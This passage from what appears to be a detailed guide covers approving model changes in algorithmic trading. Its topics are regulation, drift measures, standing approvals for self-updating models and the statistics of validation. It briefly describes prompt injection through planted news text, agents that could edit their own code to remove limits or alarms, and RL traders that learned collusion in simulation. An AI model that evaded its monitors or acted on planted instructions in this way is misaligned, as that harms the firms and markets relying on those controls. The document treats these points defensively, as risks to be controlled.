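There are good reasons for this view. A price collar, which blocks orders too far from the market price, limits the loss a bad estimate can cause on any one trade. The firm usually learns soon whether an estimate was wrong, and it has large datasets for testing the model on past prices. Validators are also scarce, and reviewing a marginally better price estimate leaves them less time to check whether the limits work. But FMSB doesn't let firms use this argument to avoid model risk management altogether. In another of its examples, a firm that declines to classify a method as a model because it has good controls is acting inconsistently with good practice.

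The main objection is that such controls stop extreme orders but not a steady run of bad ones. ESMA lists the pre-trade controls that RTS 6 prescribes: price collars, maximum order values, maximum order volumes, message limits and throttles on repeated execution. These all concern the price, size or number of orders, so an order can satisfy them all and still be a bad trade. ESMA also expects firms to check that the small orders cut from a large one don't add up to more than the original. That catches an execution algorithm stuck in a loop, but it doesn't stop the pieces of a large order that the model should never have sent.

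Under the 500-share fund's limits of €50,000 and 3%, the worst single order that gets through costs about €1,500 relative to the last trade. A badly retrained model could lose far more without any order coming near a limit. If it sends 2,000 orders a day averaging €20,000 each and loses 3 basis points on every one, the fund loses about €12,000 a day, or €3 million over 250 trading days.

FMSB also counts other safeguards, including supervision by traders and limits on market risk. These would help, but less than one might hope. If the fund's daily result has a standard deviation of €60,000, a daily loss limit of €200,000 would hardly ever trigger. An average loss of €12,000 a day would take about 100 trading days to differ from zero by two standard errors, and by then the fund would have lost €1.2 million. FMSB partly concedes this. It notes that algorithms can agree many trades in a short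 time, and tells firms to consider whether several problems in quick succession could compound each other.

The argument is therefore stronger when errors show quickly. A market maker like Firm Z does thousands of trades a day and holds most positions briefly, so a mispriced quote soon shows up in its results. The 500-share fund bets on the next hour and its results are noisy, so its controls are a poor substitute for checking the forecast. Even Firm Z has to validate its controls more than once, because ESMA expects firms to take account of the full range of signals a model might produce when they set their limits, and retraining can change that range.

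### Small changes that add up

A firm may correctly judge each of 50 weekly recalibrations immaterial, yet end the year with a very different model. In Principle 3.3 of SS1/23, the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) expects firms to test material changes, including those that build up over time in "dynamic" models, which adapt or recalibrate on their own in response to new inputs. Dynamic models include those that automatically recalculate their hyperparameters, the settings that control how a model learns, such as the length of the data window. The test should compare the outputs before and after the change with actual outcomes.

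Trading firms were among the likely targets. According to the PRA's *PS6/23* (2023), some respondents to its consultation objected that automatically recalculating test results for dynamically recalibrated models would take a lot of computing power and might not be practical for algorithmic trading. The PRA responded by merging its separate clause on dynamic recalibration into the general one on model changes, but firms still have to manage the risk that small, unchecked and untested recalibrations add up to a material change in the output. ESMA's sentence on this, three years later, is almost the same as the PRA's. The PRA's *Appendices to LIAF01/26* (2026), its latest amendments to SS1/23, do not change the principle.

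The PRA returned to the problem at two meetings with 21 firms in October 2025. Its slides, *Model Risk Management AI and ML Roundtable* (2025), warn that models which recalibrate themselves can quickly move beyond the risk appetite against which the firm validated them, and that checking them every six months may not be often enough. The PRA recommended tracking the cumulative effect of non-material changes. It also found that firms' policies broadly set no quantitative limits for monitoring.

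Such a limit only works if the firm measures from the right starting point. Suppose a model recalibrates every week, and the firm runs the new and old versions on the same market data. Under the firm's policy, a person reviews the model if the correlation between the two versions' positions falls below 0.95. If the firm always compares the new version with the previous week's, and the correlation is 0.99 each time, nobody ever reviews the model.

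Now suppose the firm compares with the last approved version instead, and each week's change is independent of the earlier ones. In standardised units, this week's positions equal 0.99 times last week's plus a new component that is uncorrelated with everything before it. The new component adds nothing to the correlation with the approved version, so each week multiplies that correlation by 0.99:

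correlation after k weeks = 0.99ᵏ

This gives a correlation of 0.951 after five weeks and 0.941 after six, so the review takes place in week 6. Without a review, the correlation would be about 0.77 after 26 weeks and 0.59 after a year.

Real changes need not be independent. If the parameters jitter around fixed values, any two versions have a correlation of about 0.99, however far apart in time they are, so the changes don't accumulate. A correlation can be treated as the cosine of the angle between two sets of positions, so 0.99 corresponds to about 8.1 degrees. If the model keeps shifting in the same direction, these angles add up in the worst case.

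| Weeks since approval | Jitter around fixed values | Independent changes | Steady shift, worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| 3 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.91 |
| 6 | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.66 |
| 11 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.01 |
| 22 | 0.99 | 0.80 | −1.00 |

In the worst case, the model holds almost exactly the opposite positions after 22 weeks, even though each week-on-week comparison still gives 0.99. Few models will go that far, but some steady drift is quite likely when a firm refits on a rolling two-year window. If the market has changed permanently, each new week of data moves the parameters in the same direction until the data from before the change have left the window.

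Approving a new version resets the comparison, so changes can still accumulate across approvals, though more slowly. If an approver signs off every six weeks after a light check, the fourth approved version has a correlation of only 0.79 with the one that validators last examined in full. A firm can also record each version's distance from the last fully validated one and set a separate, wider limit for it.

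### A rule that a firm can apply

These considerations suggest a procedure for each candidate:

1. Keep a frozen copy of the last approved version, with its settings and the definitions of its inputs.
2. Run that copy and the candidate on the same market data, covering recent months and a few stressed periods such as March 2020.
3. Compare their decisions: the correlation between their positions, the total size of those positions, how often they take opposite sides, and how many orders they place and cancel.
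4. Compare their parameters, settings and data sources.
5. Require approval if any measure exceeds its limit. Also require it for changes that a replay of past data can't assess well, such as new instruments, a new data feed or different risk limits.

Correlation ignores scale, so it can't be the only measure. If the nightly job in the 500-share fund doubles every position, the correlation with the old positions is still exactly 1. The stressed periods matter because two versions can agree on every calm day and diverge in a crash. Counting orders and cancellations helps detect changes in compliance posture, which are hard to detect from positions alone.

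It helps to measure changes in parameters as well as decisions because each comparison can miss changes. Suppose that, in typical hours, the past-return term of the fund's forecast has a standard deviation of 2.5 basis points, the imbalance term has a standard deviation of 3 basis points, and the two are uncorrelated. Ignoring the trading threshold and the cap, the retraining that moves a to +0.03 reduces the correlation between old and new positions to about 0.40, which the firm would easily notice. But if a only halves, from −0.05 to −0.025, the correlation is still about 0.955, so the change would pass a minimum of 0.95. Comparing parameters would show that the model's response to past returns had halved. It would also show a large change in the weight on an input that barely varied during the replay.

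Parameter changes alone are a poor guide to whether a model has changed materially, particularly in neural networks. Swapping two of a network's internal units, along with their connections, can change many of the stored numbers without altering any output. Retraining from a different random start can also produce very different parameters but nearly the same trades. For such models, reviewers have to rely mainly on comparing decisions before and after the change.

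A correlation limit of 0.95 is rather loose, although it sounds strict. For two sets of positions of equal size, a correlation of 0.95 means that the typical difference between them is about 32% of a typical position (the square root of 2 × 0.05). At 0.99 it is still 14%. A firm may find it easier to start from the difference it can tolerate in euros and work back to a correlation. It also needs to know how much of the difference is noise, and can estimate this by refitting the approved model several times on random samples of that model's training data. If those versions have a correlation of only 0.97 with each other, a limit of 0.98 would needlessly send nearly every candidate to the approver.

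The computing burden that worried the PRA's respondents is small for a simple model. The 500-share fund's hourly decisions require about a million forecasts a year, each a sum of two products, and an ordinary computer can calculate them in seconds. A model that reacts to every change in an order book may have to process many millions of messages a day, so its owner could replay a sample of days instead. In either case, software should calculate the measures, because developers who classify their own changes have an incentive to call them small.

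Candidates within the limits can go live under a standing approval, as long as the firm logs them and keeps measuring each one against the same approved version. The firm should also periodically review its models together. The PRA observed that models which seem minor individually can be more material in combination when a firm uses identical techniques across several portfolios. If ten desks refit similar models on data from the same turbulent month, the models may all shift towards the same shares. Each could stay within its own limit while the firm builds up a large position that nobody has approved.

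## Models that change themselves while trading

A firm that recalibrates a model weekly can compare the new version with the last approved one before trading with it. Some systems change during the trading day, which leaves no time for this comparison. Product descriptions often don't make clear which systems do this, because vendors call many trading products "adaptive", whether the program follows a fixed rule for volatile markets or rewrites its own rules.

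### A test for self-modifying changes

A firm can test whether a system has changed its own policy or only reacted to the market. It saves a copy of the running system on Monday and another on Friday, feeds both the same wide range of inputs, and compares their actions. If the copies act alike, the policy stayed fixed and the system was only reacting. If they act differently, the policy changed during the week, and the change was self-modifying if no person started it. For a system that randomises its actions, the firm compares how often each copy chooses each action.

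Deciding what counts as an input is hard. Suppose the 500-share fund divides its positions by an estimate of volatility over the past 20 days. The estimate differs between Monday and Friday, so the two copies would take different positions after the same hour of trading. But if the firm treats the estimate as an input and gives both copies an estimate of 20%, they act alike. A developer could use the same argument to excuse almost any change. If the weights a and b also count as inputs, even a model that relearns them all day has a fixed policy. The argument is mathematically correct, because every learning system is a fixed function of everything it has observed.

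The test should therefore count a stored quantity as an input only if its formula is fixed, the system keeps it within a stated range, and validators have tested the system across that range. A volatility estimate limited to between 5% and 100% passes easily. Two regression weights could pass if their range is narrow, though this is close to giving them a standing approval. The millions of weights in a neural network cannot pass, because nobody can test more than a tiny fraction of their combinations.

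| System | What it carries over between decisions | Self-modifying? |
|---|---|---|
| Rolling volatility estimate | One number with a fixed formula and a tested range | No |
| Switch between two approved strategies | Which strategy is active | No, if the switching rule is fixed |
| Online learner | Weights that it updates after each trade | Yes |
| Reinforcement-learning execution agent that keeps learning live | Estimates of how well each action works | Yes |
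| Language-model agent that writes lessons or edits its prompt or code | Text or code that shapes later decisions | Yes |

The rule for switching between the two approved strategies still needs its own approval. If the strategies hold opposite positions of €20 million, each switch trades €40 million, which costs €12,000 at 3 basis points. Ten switches on a volatile day would cost €120,000. If the system learns from recent profits which strategy to use, the switching rule changes and the system is self-modifying.

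Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and reward. An execution agent of this kind might sell a large client order in pieces, choosing every few seconds how many shares to offer and at what price. It keeps an estimate, Q, of how well each action works in each state (the time left, the shares left, the gap between buying and selling prices), and corrects it after each action:

new Q = old Q + step × (reward + best Q in the next state − old Q)

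If the broker turns this update off before release, the agent passes the test, however it was trained. If the update stays on, the agent's ratings of possible actions change with every order. Most such agents also explore, meaning they sometimes try an action they currently rate as inferior. An agent that places 10,000 orders a day and explores on 1% of them handles 100 orders a day in a way it rates as worse, for clients to whom the broker owes best execution.

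A language-model agent is the easiest case to misjudge because its behavior can change even when its weights don't. The weights may never change, since an outside supplier often holds them. But suppose that after an afternoon of losses the agent writes "do not buy shares that fell in the last hour" to a memory file, and reads that file before every later decision. On Friday it would not make trades that it would have made on Monday. Validators can't test the range of possible notes as they would test a range of volatilities. If the agent can edit its own code, it could also remove a limit, unless that limit is in a separate system it can't reach.

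A supplier that replaces the underlying language model also changes the policy, though the system has not modified itself. The firm could still detect this change by comparing the Monday and Friday copies, if it can save or call the older model.

### Why nobody can sign each update

An online learner changes its weights whenever it learns the outcome of a forecast. The general rule is:

new weights = old weights − step × gradient of the loss

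The gradient is the direction in which the forecast error grows fastest, so each update moves the weights slightly in the opposite direction. For a linear forecast and squared errors, this is the earlier update rule for *a*. The update for *b* is the same, except that it uses the imbalance instead of the past return.

The 500-share fund gets about 4,000 outcomes a day. If a reviewer spent ten minutes on the update from each one, the fund would need about 83 people working eight-hour days. More staff would not solve the problem, because each update starts from the weights that the last one produced, so a ten-minute review delays every later update. Reviewing updates one at a time would also reveal very little, because almost every update is tiny and looks harmless by itself, and the risk comes from their combined effect.

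What a person can sensibly approve is the step size. Suppose that hourly returns and forecast errors both have a standard deviation of 0.5%, that outcomes are independent, and that the best value of a is constant at −0.05. The learner never settles on that value. It keeps wandering around it, with a standard deviation of about:

standard deviation of forecast errors × √(step / 2)

| Step | Time to absorb about 63% of a lasting market change | Standard deviation of a |
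|---|---|---|
| 50 | 800 outcomes, or under two hours | 0.025 |
| 2 | 20,000 outcomes, or five trading days | 0.005 |

With a step of 50, a is only two standard deviations from zero, so it has the wrong sign about 2% of the time even when the market has not changed. With a step of 2, the sign is almost never wrong, but the model takes a week to catch up with a real change. Real shares move together, so a wanders more than these figures imply. Choosing between the two steps is a decision about risk that a human approver can understand, and it covers a million updates a year.

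### Three ways to control a learning system

The most conservative design freezes the live version and lets a separate copy learn. The copy receives the same market data and can update itself at any time, but it can't send orders. From time to time the firm takes a snapshot of the copy and puts it through the same testing, validation and approval as any other candidate.

A forecasting model loses little performance this way, because its copy's forecasts can be checked against actual outcomes without trading on them. In Dasari's loan experiment, a frozen model with scheduled retraining was only about one percentage point less accurate than a model that kept updating itself. An execution agent loses more, because its copy has data on how the market responded to the live agent's orders, but not on how it would have responded to the copy's own. The copy therefore has to learn from a simulator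 or from choices it did not make.

In another design, the system proposes each new version and waits for a person to approve it. This works if there are few proposals and the reviewer can understand them. A language-model agent that suggests one lesson each evening could work this way, since the reviewer can read the lesson. But the firm also has to replay past days with and without a lesson such as "Be careful after large falls" to learn whether it makes the agent trade a little less or stop altogether.

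The remaining option is a standing approval of the update procedure. Its limits should cover the size of the change, the data, the frequency of updates and the money at stake. The approval also needs an expiry date and conditions under which it suspends itself. For a weekly retrain of the 500-share model, it could look like this:

| Term | Wording |
|---|---|
| Procedure | Each Saturday, the retraining job may refit a and b by least squares with training code 3.2 and release the result before Monday's open. |
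| Data | The job uses the latest 104 weeks of hourly data from the current suppliers. It stops if more than 1% of values are missing or stale. Leaving out any period requires a separate signature. |
| Size | a stays between −0.065 and −0.035. b stays within 20% of its value in version 14, the last version that a person approved individually. In the standard replay, positions have a correlation of at least 0.97 with those of version 14, and their total size differs by at most 10%. |
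| Frequency | One release a week. After a failed run, the job waits until the next Saturday. |
| Exposure | Long and short positions together stay below €15 million. |
| Exclusions | This approval does not cover changes to code, settings, inputs, suppliers, traded shares, pre-trade controls or these terms. |
| Suspension | Releases stop and version 14 returns if any check fails or does not run, or if the fund loses more than €400,000 over five trading days. Only the approver may lift the suspension. |
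| Period | 4 January to 2 April 2027. |
| Approver | Name, role, signature, date and time. |

The size limits overlap on purpose. The figures here use the earlier assumptions about the two inputs and ignore the trading threshold and the cap on each position. Raising both weights to the top of their ranges produces positions that have a correlation of 0.999 with version 14's. The correlation limit would allow this change, but the limit on total size blocks it because the positions would be 24% larger. If weight a moves to the weak end of its range and weight b moves to the strong end, the correlation falls to about 0.971, just inside the correlation limit.

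The exposure limit allows the position of about €9 million that the model would hold on an ordinary day, but prevents the €50 million position it would build after a 2% market fall. The loss trigger is about three standard deviations of a normal five-day result. The data clause requires a signature before anyone drops an inconvenient month from the training data.

EU firms should be careful about how wide they set such limits. ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) makes no exception to the duty to approve material changes for those a firm planned in advance. A standing approval is therefore safest when it covers only changes too small to be material and the firm records why it judged them so. A firm that used one to cover a material change would have to argue that signing the procedure in January counts as reviewing a change that happened in March. ESMA has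 not endorsed that argument, and it is hard to sustain because Article 11 of RTS 6 requires prior review.

### Does approving the procedure cover its results?

The case for standing approval resembles the way firms treat human traders. A bank doesn't sign off each of a trader's decisions, or each change of mind about the market. It hires someone competent, sets limits, watches the results and withdraws the mandate if something goes wrong. Applied to a learning system, the argument has three premises:

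1. The approver understands the update procedure.
2. The limits bound the harm that any resulting version can do.
3. The firm detects breaches in time to act.

If all three hold, the approver seems to know enough about every version the procedure could produce, so a separate signature for each would add nothing.

The problem with the first premise is that someone can understand a procedure without understanding its output. Least squares has been understood for two centuries, but it can still turn a bet on rebounds into a bet on further falls. The output depends on data that does not exist when the approver signs, and other traders can influence that data. Someone who places large orders and cancels them before they trade can distort the fund's imbalance measure. This spoils one decision in a frozen model, but it also changes the future behaviour of a model that learns from the measure. If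 the model has two weights, the fund can answer this objection by testing the corners of their permitted range before anyone signs. A large network has too many possible versions to test this way, and for an agent that rewrites its own instructions, it is doubtful that anyone understands even the procedure.

The second premise is true only of harms that the limits measure. Under the sample approval, the fund could be just short of its loss trigger when every position moves 5% against it. It would then lose a further €750,000 before anything stopped it. The total loss of about €1.15 million is nearly three times the trigger, though it is still bounded. A slow loss of €12,000 a day would never trip the trigger, and could add up to €780,000 over the 13 weeks. The expiry date limits that loss, which is a good reason to keep the approval period short and to make renewal depend on a real review.

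Harm to other people is harder to limit. An execution agent rewarded for good prices could learn to move the market in its favour by placing and cancelling orders, which may be illegal at any size. In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (2025), Dou, Goldstein and Ji simulated simplified markets in which reinforcement-learning traders came to earn collusive profits without communicating or being told to cooperate. If something similar happened on a real exchange, each firm's agent could stay within its position and loss limits and would look unusually successful.

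A firm detects only the breaches it has defined. If larger positions have recently made money, updates will push a learning model towards its size limit and keep it there without breaching it, so positions that were meant to be rare become normal. Firms should track how close each release comes to its limits and treat several near misses in a row as a reason to suspend. The monitoring also has to run outside the system it monitors, since an agent that can edit its own code might otherwise edit its alarms.

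The comparison with human traders is weaker than it looks. A trader usually changes gradually, can explain a new view to a manager and risks losing their career. A retrained model can reverse its behaviour across 500 shares between Friday and Monday. The argument still works well enough for the weekly refit of two weights, because the fund can test the whole permitted range in advance. It works for an execution agent that learns live only if the range of actions is narrow and the firm also watches for manipulative patterns. It fails for a language-model agent that can freely rewrite its instructions, because none of the argument's premises is secure in that case. The firm should freeze the live version of such an agent and review each proposed change.

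### Change plans for medical devices and high-risk AI

Medical regulators have already turned standing approval into a formal procedure. In 2022, Congress gave the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explicit power to approve a predetermined change control plan together with a device. The FDA issued its final guidance on such plans for AI-enabled devices in December 2024. A plan has three parts: a description of the intended changes; a protocol for collecting data, retraining the model, and testing and releasing the changes; and an assessment of their benefits and risks. The manufacturer can then make the listed changes without a new submission if it follows the protocol. For example, a company could use images from a new type of scanner to retrain software that finds tumours, and release the result if it meets the accuracy targets in the plan.

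This is close to the sample approval above, but the FDA's version has two protections that trading lacks. An outside regulator examines the plan before the first change, whereas a trading firm approves its own. The manufacturer can also check a retrained device against cases with a known diagnosis. A trading model has no such set of correct answers, because trades that made money last year may lose money this year. Other traders also respond to a new algorithm, whereas tumours don't change in response to a new detector. A trading firm that borrows the FDA's structure should therefore allow smaller changes and shorter periods than a device maker might.

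The EU's AI Act has a similar provision for high-risk systems that continue to learn after release. Under Article 43, a change does not count as a substantial modification if the provider determined it in advance and described it in the technical documentation at the initial conformity assessment. The system can then make that change without a new assessment.

Trading firms can't rely on this provision. ESMA notes that AI-based algorithmic trading is currently outside the Act's high-risk uses, although the list is reviewed annually, and Linklaters agrees. This spares firms the Act's heaviest duties, but RTS 6 still applies. The AI Act lets a provider keep a change out of the "substantial" category by documenting it beforehand, whereas ESMA's definition treats a change that may alter a trading algorithm's behaviour as material even if it was foreseen.

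### Learning agents in practice and in research

Banks have used reinforcement learning to execute client orders for years. JPMorgan introduced LOXM, trained on past and simulated trades, in its European equities business in 2017. Royal Bank of Canada launched Aiden, which uses deep reinforcement learning, in 2020. RBC has promoted Aiden as able to adapt to changing markets, but a model with fixed weights can also do this, for instance by trading more slowly when prices jump. Neither bank has made clear publicly whether the weights change during live trading or only between releases. A client or supervisor could ask for a comparison of the model's weights on Monday and Friday.

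Most of the evidence on agents that revise themselves comes from simulations. *ATLAS* (2025) tested language-model agents trading shares in different market conditions, with a second process rewriting the trading agent's prompt based on its trading results. The rewritten prompts consistently did better than fixed ones. Having the agent reflect on its past decisions, which is closer to writing lessons to memory, did not systematically improve its performance. This result is a reason not to approve lessons merely because they sound reasonable.

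*R&D-Agent-Quant* (2025) goes further by using language-model agents to propose new signals and forecasting models, code them, test them on historical data and use the results to choose what to try next. The paper reports up to twice the annualised returns of standard signal libraries, with about 70% fewer signals. The agents work in a research environment, so they produce candidates for the approval gate and do not change a live system. Historical tests of language models need particular caution because a model's training data may include what happened in the tested period.

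In October and November 2025, the research firm Nof1 ran Alpha Arena, a contest in which six language models each received $10,000 of real money to trade crypto derivatives. Four lost money, and two of them lost more than half. The contest shows how autonomous agents traded over a couple of weeks, but it didn't test whether self-revision helps or hurts, because the models' weights were fixed throughout. Dutta's crypto study included a model that kept updating itself, but that model placed no orders. A firm that wants to let an agent revise itself while trading real money therefore has very little public evidence to rely on, and would have to produce its own in shadow runs.

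### US guidance on generative and agentic systems

The main US guidance on model risk, SR 26-2, does not cover the systems that are hardest to approve. In a footnote, the Federal Reserve and the other banking agencies exclude generative and agentic AI models because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". The agencies keep other AI models within the guidance and say that a bank's own risk management should determine the controls for anything excluded.

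The online learner in the 500-share example is therefore covered, and a language-model agent is excluded. It is less clear whether the execution agent is covered. Specialists call any reinforcement-learning program an "agent", but the footnote does not define "agentic", and the agencies probably meant systems that plan and carry out tasks with tools. A bank would be unwise to assume that the execution agent is excluded because of its name. If the bank treats it as an ordinary model, it gets workable principles for validation and monitoring, and loses nothing if an examiner later disagrees.

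Even for the models it covers, the guidance is less specific than its predecessor. According to Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), the new guidance drops the detailed discussion of early-warning metrics and code checks, and puts less weight on the organisational independence of validators. The earlier detail and emphasis would have helped a bank supervising a model that changes every hour.

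The OCC's non-binding framework for examiners partly fills the gap for national banks. The OCC includes market activities among the uses it covers, and suggests classifying systems more by their potential consequences, the agency people give them and the degree of human oversight than by their technical sophistication. In its example, a simple rules-based agent that can initiate transactions may be riskier than an advanced model that only helps with internal drafts.

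Mayer Brown's *The OCC's Supervisory Framework For "Super Intelligence"* (2026) makes several suggestions that would suit a standing approval. It describes a written statement of purpose, made before deployment and again after a material change, with boundaries that the bank can test. The statement may separate what the system can do alone from what requires review or approval. Activity outside the approved purpose may count as a control failure "even when the resulting output or action appears reasonable". For example, if an agent approved for European shares teaches itself to trade options, the bank may have a control failure even if the options make a profit.

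The OCC also recognises that a single validation before release may be insufficient when a system's behaviour changes through model updates, prompts or third-party modifications, as Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026) explains. Steptoe adds that giving an agent more authority or access can materially alter its risk even if the underlying model stays the same. The OCC also warns of prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in text that the agent reads. If a trading agent has a memory, one planted sentence in a news item could influence its orders for weeks. National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework* lists the framework's safeguards, including human approval for consequential decisions, records that let a bank reconstruct what an agent did, and procedures to suspend the agent and reverse harmful actions.

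Examiners had been asking about these controls for months before the framework appeared. In June 2026, CNA's *Exclusive-US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies* reported, from unnamed sources, that regulators were relying on existing rules rather than writing new ones, and wanted to know whether banks had kill switches. By October, according to Reuters' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026), the OCC, the Federal Reserve and the FDIC were asking how banks limit agents, monitor and approve their actions, audit their decisions and shut them down. The agencies declined to comment, so these accounts reflect what a few people at banks or regulators had noticed, not official policy.

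The FDIC has also asked the public how its examinations of information technology should change. This request is separate from the one on model risk and AI that the three agencies promised in April. FedScoop's *FDIC mulling changes to IT examination program as AI threats grow* reports that the FDIC wants to distinguish unsafe adoption from "appropriately controlled experimentation". A copy of a model that keeps learning but cannot send orders would be a good example of the latter.

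FINRA, the industry body that oversees US broker-dealers, has kept its rules technology-neutral. In October 2026 its chief information officer, Steve Randich, said that firms' supervisory obligations "don't change because of AI", according to IT Brew's *How FINRA is using AI*. He said FINRA was looking at whether firms update their models properly, and wanted identifiable people to be accountable for the results, especially as systems become more autonomous. FINRA's annual oversight report, published in December 2025, had already listed agents that act without human validation and approval as a risk, and suggested that firms consider where to keep a person in the loop. These statements don't specify whether a broker may approve an update procedure instead of each update. They do mean that a broker can't defend itself against a complaint about a bad trade by saying that the agent had changed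 itself since a person last checked it.

Less is settled about retail platforms that let customers trade through AI agents. In June 2026, Democratic members of the House Financial Services Committee asked the chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission for the agency's view. Jarvis (2026), in *Dem Lawmakers Probe SEC On Brokerage AI Agents*, quotes their concern about broker-dealers' responsibilities and "the accountability of AI developers". On these platforms, the customer may choose the agent, an outside developer may update it and the broker sends its orders to the market, so it is unclear which of them should approve a change.

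## The evidence an approver needs

An approver has to judge a candidate mostly from seven tests that other people ran. The order of the tests matters because a good result on unseen data is worthless if the data contained future prices. A shadow run also takes weeks, so it makes sense to reject a bad candidate before starting one.

The law requires only some of the evidence an approver needs. Under RTS 6, a firm's test methods must ensure that an algorithm does not behave in an unintended way, follows the rules of the trading venues, and keeps working in stressed markets without adding to the disorder. The regulation does not require a candidate to be profitable, or better than the version it replaces. A firm that wants evidence of either has to set its own tests.

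### Checking the data and repeating the training run

The developers first check the training data for missing and repeated values, wrong units and changed definitions, such as the new supplier's version of order imbalance. They also have to confirm that each value would have been available when the model used it. Suppose the 500-share fund timestamps an imbalance figure 11:00, but the supplier calculates it at 11:05. The model then forecasts the return from 11:00 to 12:00 using a figure that was not available until five minutes into that hour.

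Later tests on historical data will not reveal such a leak. Gencay (2026), in *What survives honest evaluation?*, gave a trading rule the next day's return as an input. The rule's Sharpe ratio, the average return above cash divided by the standard deviation of returns, was 34.7 in the period used for design and 51.5 in a later one. The rule also got a perfect score on the statistical correction described below. Nobody would believe a Sharpe ratio of 35, but a real leak might raise the ratio from 0.5 to 1.5, which looks like a real improvement. Data checks also can't show whether clean data still describes the market the candidate will trade in.

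Someone other than the developer then repeats the training run from the recorded code, data and settings. With least squares, a and b should match the candidate's to many decimal places. For a neural network, the reviewer compares decisions instead. A mismatch can reveal a hand-edited file or an omitted week of data. Mismatches may be common. *Implementation Risk in Portfolio Backtesting* (Yin, Miki and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of 168 finance research teams in which the original code and data reproduced the finding in only 52% of 1,000 tests. A match doesn't rule out mistakes in the code, because the repeated run would repeat them.

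### Unseen data and stress scenarios

For the third test, the developers train the candidate without the most recent data, perhaps the last 12 weeks, and measure its forecasts on those weeks. This can reveal overfitting, where a model has learned chance patterns in its training data that won't recur. The data counts as unseen only once, because if the team looks at the result, changes the model and tests again, it has started to fit the model to the test. Many teams refit the model on all the data before release, including the latest weeks, but this produces new parameters that nobody has tested on later data. They should then treat the refitted version as a new candidate, and the shadow run becomes its only test on later data.

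Twelve weeks may not include a crisis, so the fourth test runs the candidate through stressed markets. FMSB recommends including volatile conditions and scenarios with little or poor market data. The fund could replay March 2020, then simulate an hour in which all 500 shares fall 5% and another in which half the imbalance values are missing. These runs show which trades the candidate would attempt, but not how likely each scenario is or how other traders would respond.

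A firm can easily confuse this with the stress test in Article 10 of RTS 6, which requires firms to test their systems every year with twice the highest message and trading volumes of the previous six months. A system can pass that test by handling the volume, even if its trading decisions are poor.

### Comparison, shadow run and first real orders

The comparison with the live version uses the measures that decide whether a change is material. A list of the 20 hours and shares where the two versions disagree most also helps the approver. An experienced trader can often spot a pattern in it, such as the candidate buying heavily just after companies cut their dividends. The comparison cannot show which version is right.

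In the shadow run, the candidate receives live data for the first time. Values can arrive late, feeds can drop out, and inputs that were complete in the research database can be blank during trading. The run also exposes leaks of future data into the earlier tests, because that data isn't available live. Replaying the same days afterwards in the research system is a useful check. If the decisions differ, the research system doesn't represent live conditions, and the earlier test results are in doubt.

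A shadow run does not show how the market reacts to the candidate's orders, because the candidate sends none. The simulator has to assume a price for each trade. If it uses the last traded price, but the fund's real orders would move the price 2 basis points against the fund, then a forecast gain of 4 basis points would really be only 2. Orders that wait in the order book are even harder to simulate, since they tend to trade just when the price is about to move the wrong way. FMSB similarly warns that back-tests, which are simulations on past data, may not accurately reflect how the market reacts to a new or updated model.

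Only a small live allocation provides evidence on this. Article 8 of RTS 6 already requires limits to be set before deployment on the number of instruments, the price, value and number of orders, the strategy's positions and the number of venues. A fund can set these limits low at first and trade at 10% of normal size. It will then see real fees, rejected orders and execution prices. But small orders move prices less than large ones. Under a common rule of thumb, also used in Gencay's simulator, price impact rises with the square root of order size. An impact of 0.5 basis points at 10% size would become about 1.6 at full size, so the fund should increase the size in steps and measure the impact at each.

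### How little a profit record proves

A month of profit or loss in live trading is nearly useless as evidence of the candidate's skill. The candidate's advantage is measured by its information ratio (IR), which is its mean yearly extra return over the live version divided by the standard deviation of that extra return. If yearly extra returns are independent and roughly normal, the test statistic after T years has a mean of IR × √T and a standard deviation of 1.

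In a one-sided 5% test, the pass mark is 1.645, which a candidate with no advantage exceeds 5% of the time. For a better candidate to pass 80% of the time (80% power), its average must lie 0.842 above that mark:

IR × √T = 1.645 + 0.842 = 2.487

T = (2.487 / IR)² ≈ 6.2 / IR²

| True information ratio | Years needed | Chance of passing after one month |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 5% |
| 0.5 | 25 | 7% |
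| 1 | 6.2 | 9% |
| 2 | 1.5 | 14% |

An information ratio of 0.5 would be a worthwhile improvement for most funds, but it would take 25 years to confirm from profits. Even an exceptional ratio of 2 would take a year and a half to confirm, and most firms will have retrained the model several times by then.

Gencay similarly calculates that a strategy with a true Sharpe ratio of 0.6 needs about 11 years to reach a test statistic of 2. This is optimistic, because 2 is only the average result after 11 years, and about half of such strategies would still fall short. In his tests, a trend-following strategy returned 55% over nine held-out years but had a statistic of only about 1.5. A portfolio with random weights returned 23% over the same years.

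Forecast errors are much better evidence. Suppose the right value of a has moved from −0.05 to −0.03, and the candidate has found it. Hourly returns have a standard deviation of 50 basis points, so the two versions' forecasts typically differ by 0.02 × 50 = 1 basis point. Both versions miss by about 50, so their squared errors average about 2,500. The candidate's is lower by 1² = 1 on average, but for a single forecast the difference has a standard deviation of about 2 × 50 × 1 = 100. The ratio of mean to standard deviation is therefore 0.01 per forecast, and the same formula gives:

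number of forecasts = (2.487 / 0.01)² ≈ 62,000

The fund makes 4,000 forecasts a day, so the test would take about 16 trading days if the forecasts were independent. Because shares move together, the forecasts may carry only a quarter as much information, in which case the test would take about three months, still far less than 25 years. The fund can also avoid the wait by running the test on 12 weeks of held-back data.

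Forecast errors give an approver more evidence than profit does. A month's profit reduces 80,000 forecasts to about 20 daily results, and a few large positions may decide most of them. Both versions also face the same returns, so subtracting one version's squared error from the other's cancels most of the noise. To allow for shares that move together, validators can estimate the uncertainty by resampling whole blocks of days. *Macro Economists in the Machine* describes such a method, by Ledoit and Wolf, for comparing two Sharpe ratios in short records.

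Better forecasts may not raise profits. If the only forecasts that improve are those below the fund's 4-basis-point threshold, profits stay the same. The approver therefore also needs a replay with realistic costs, mainly to check that the improvement is large enough to raise profits.

### The best of many candidates

These calculations assume that the team tested a single candidate. If it instead tests 100 independent candidates on one year of data, each with a true Sharpe ratio of zero, the measured ratios will have a standard deviation of about 1, and the highest will average about 2.5. The expected highest ratio is about 1.5 with ten candidates and about 3.2 with 1,000.

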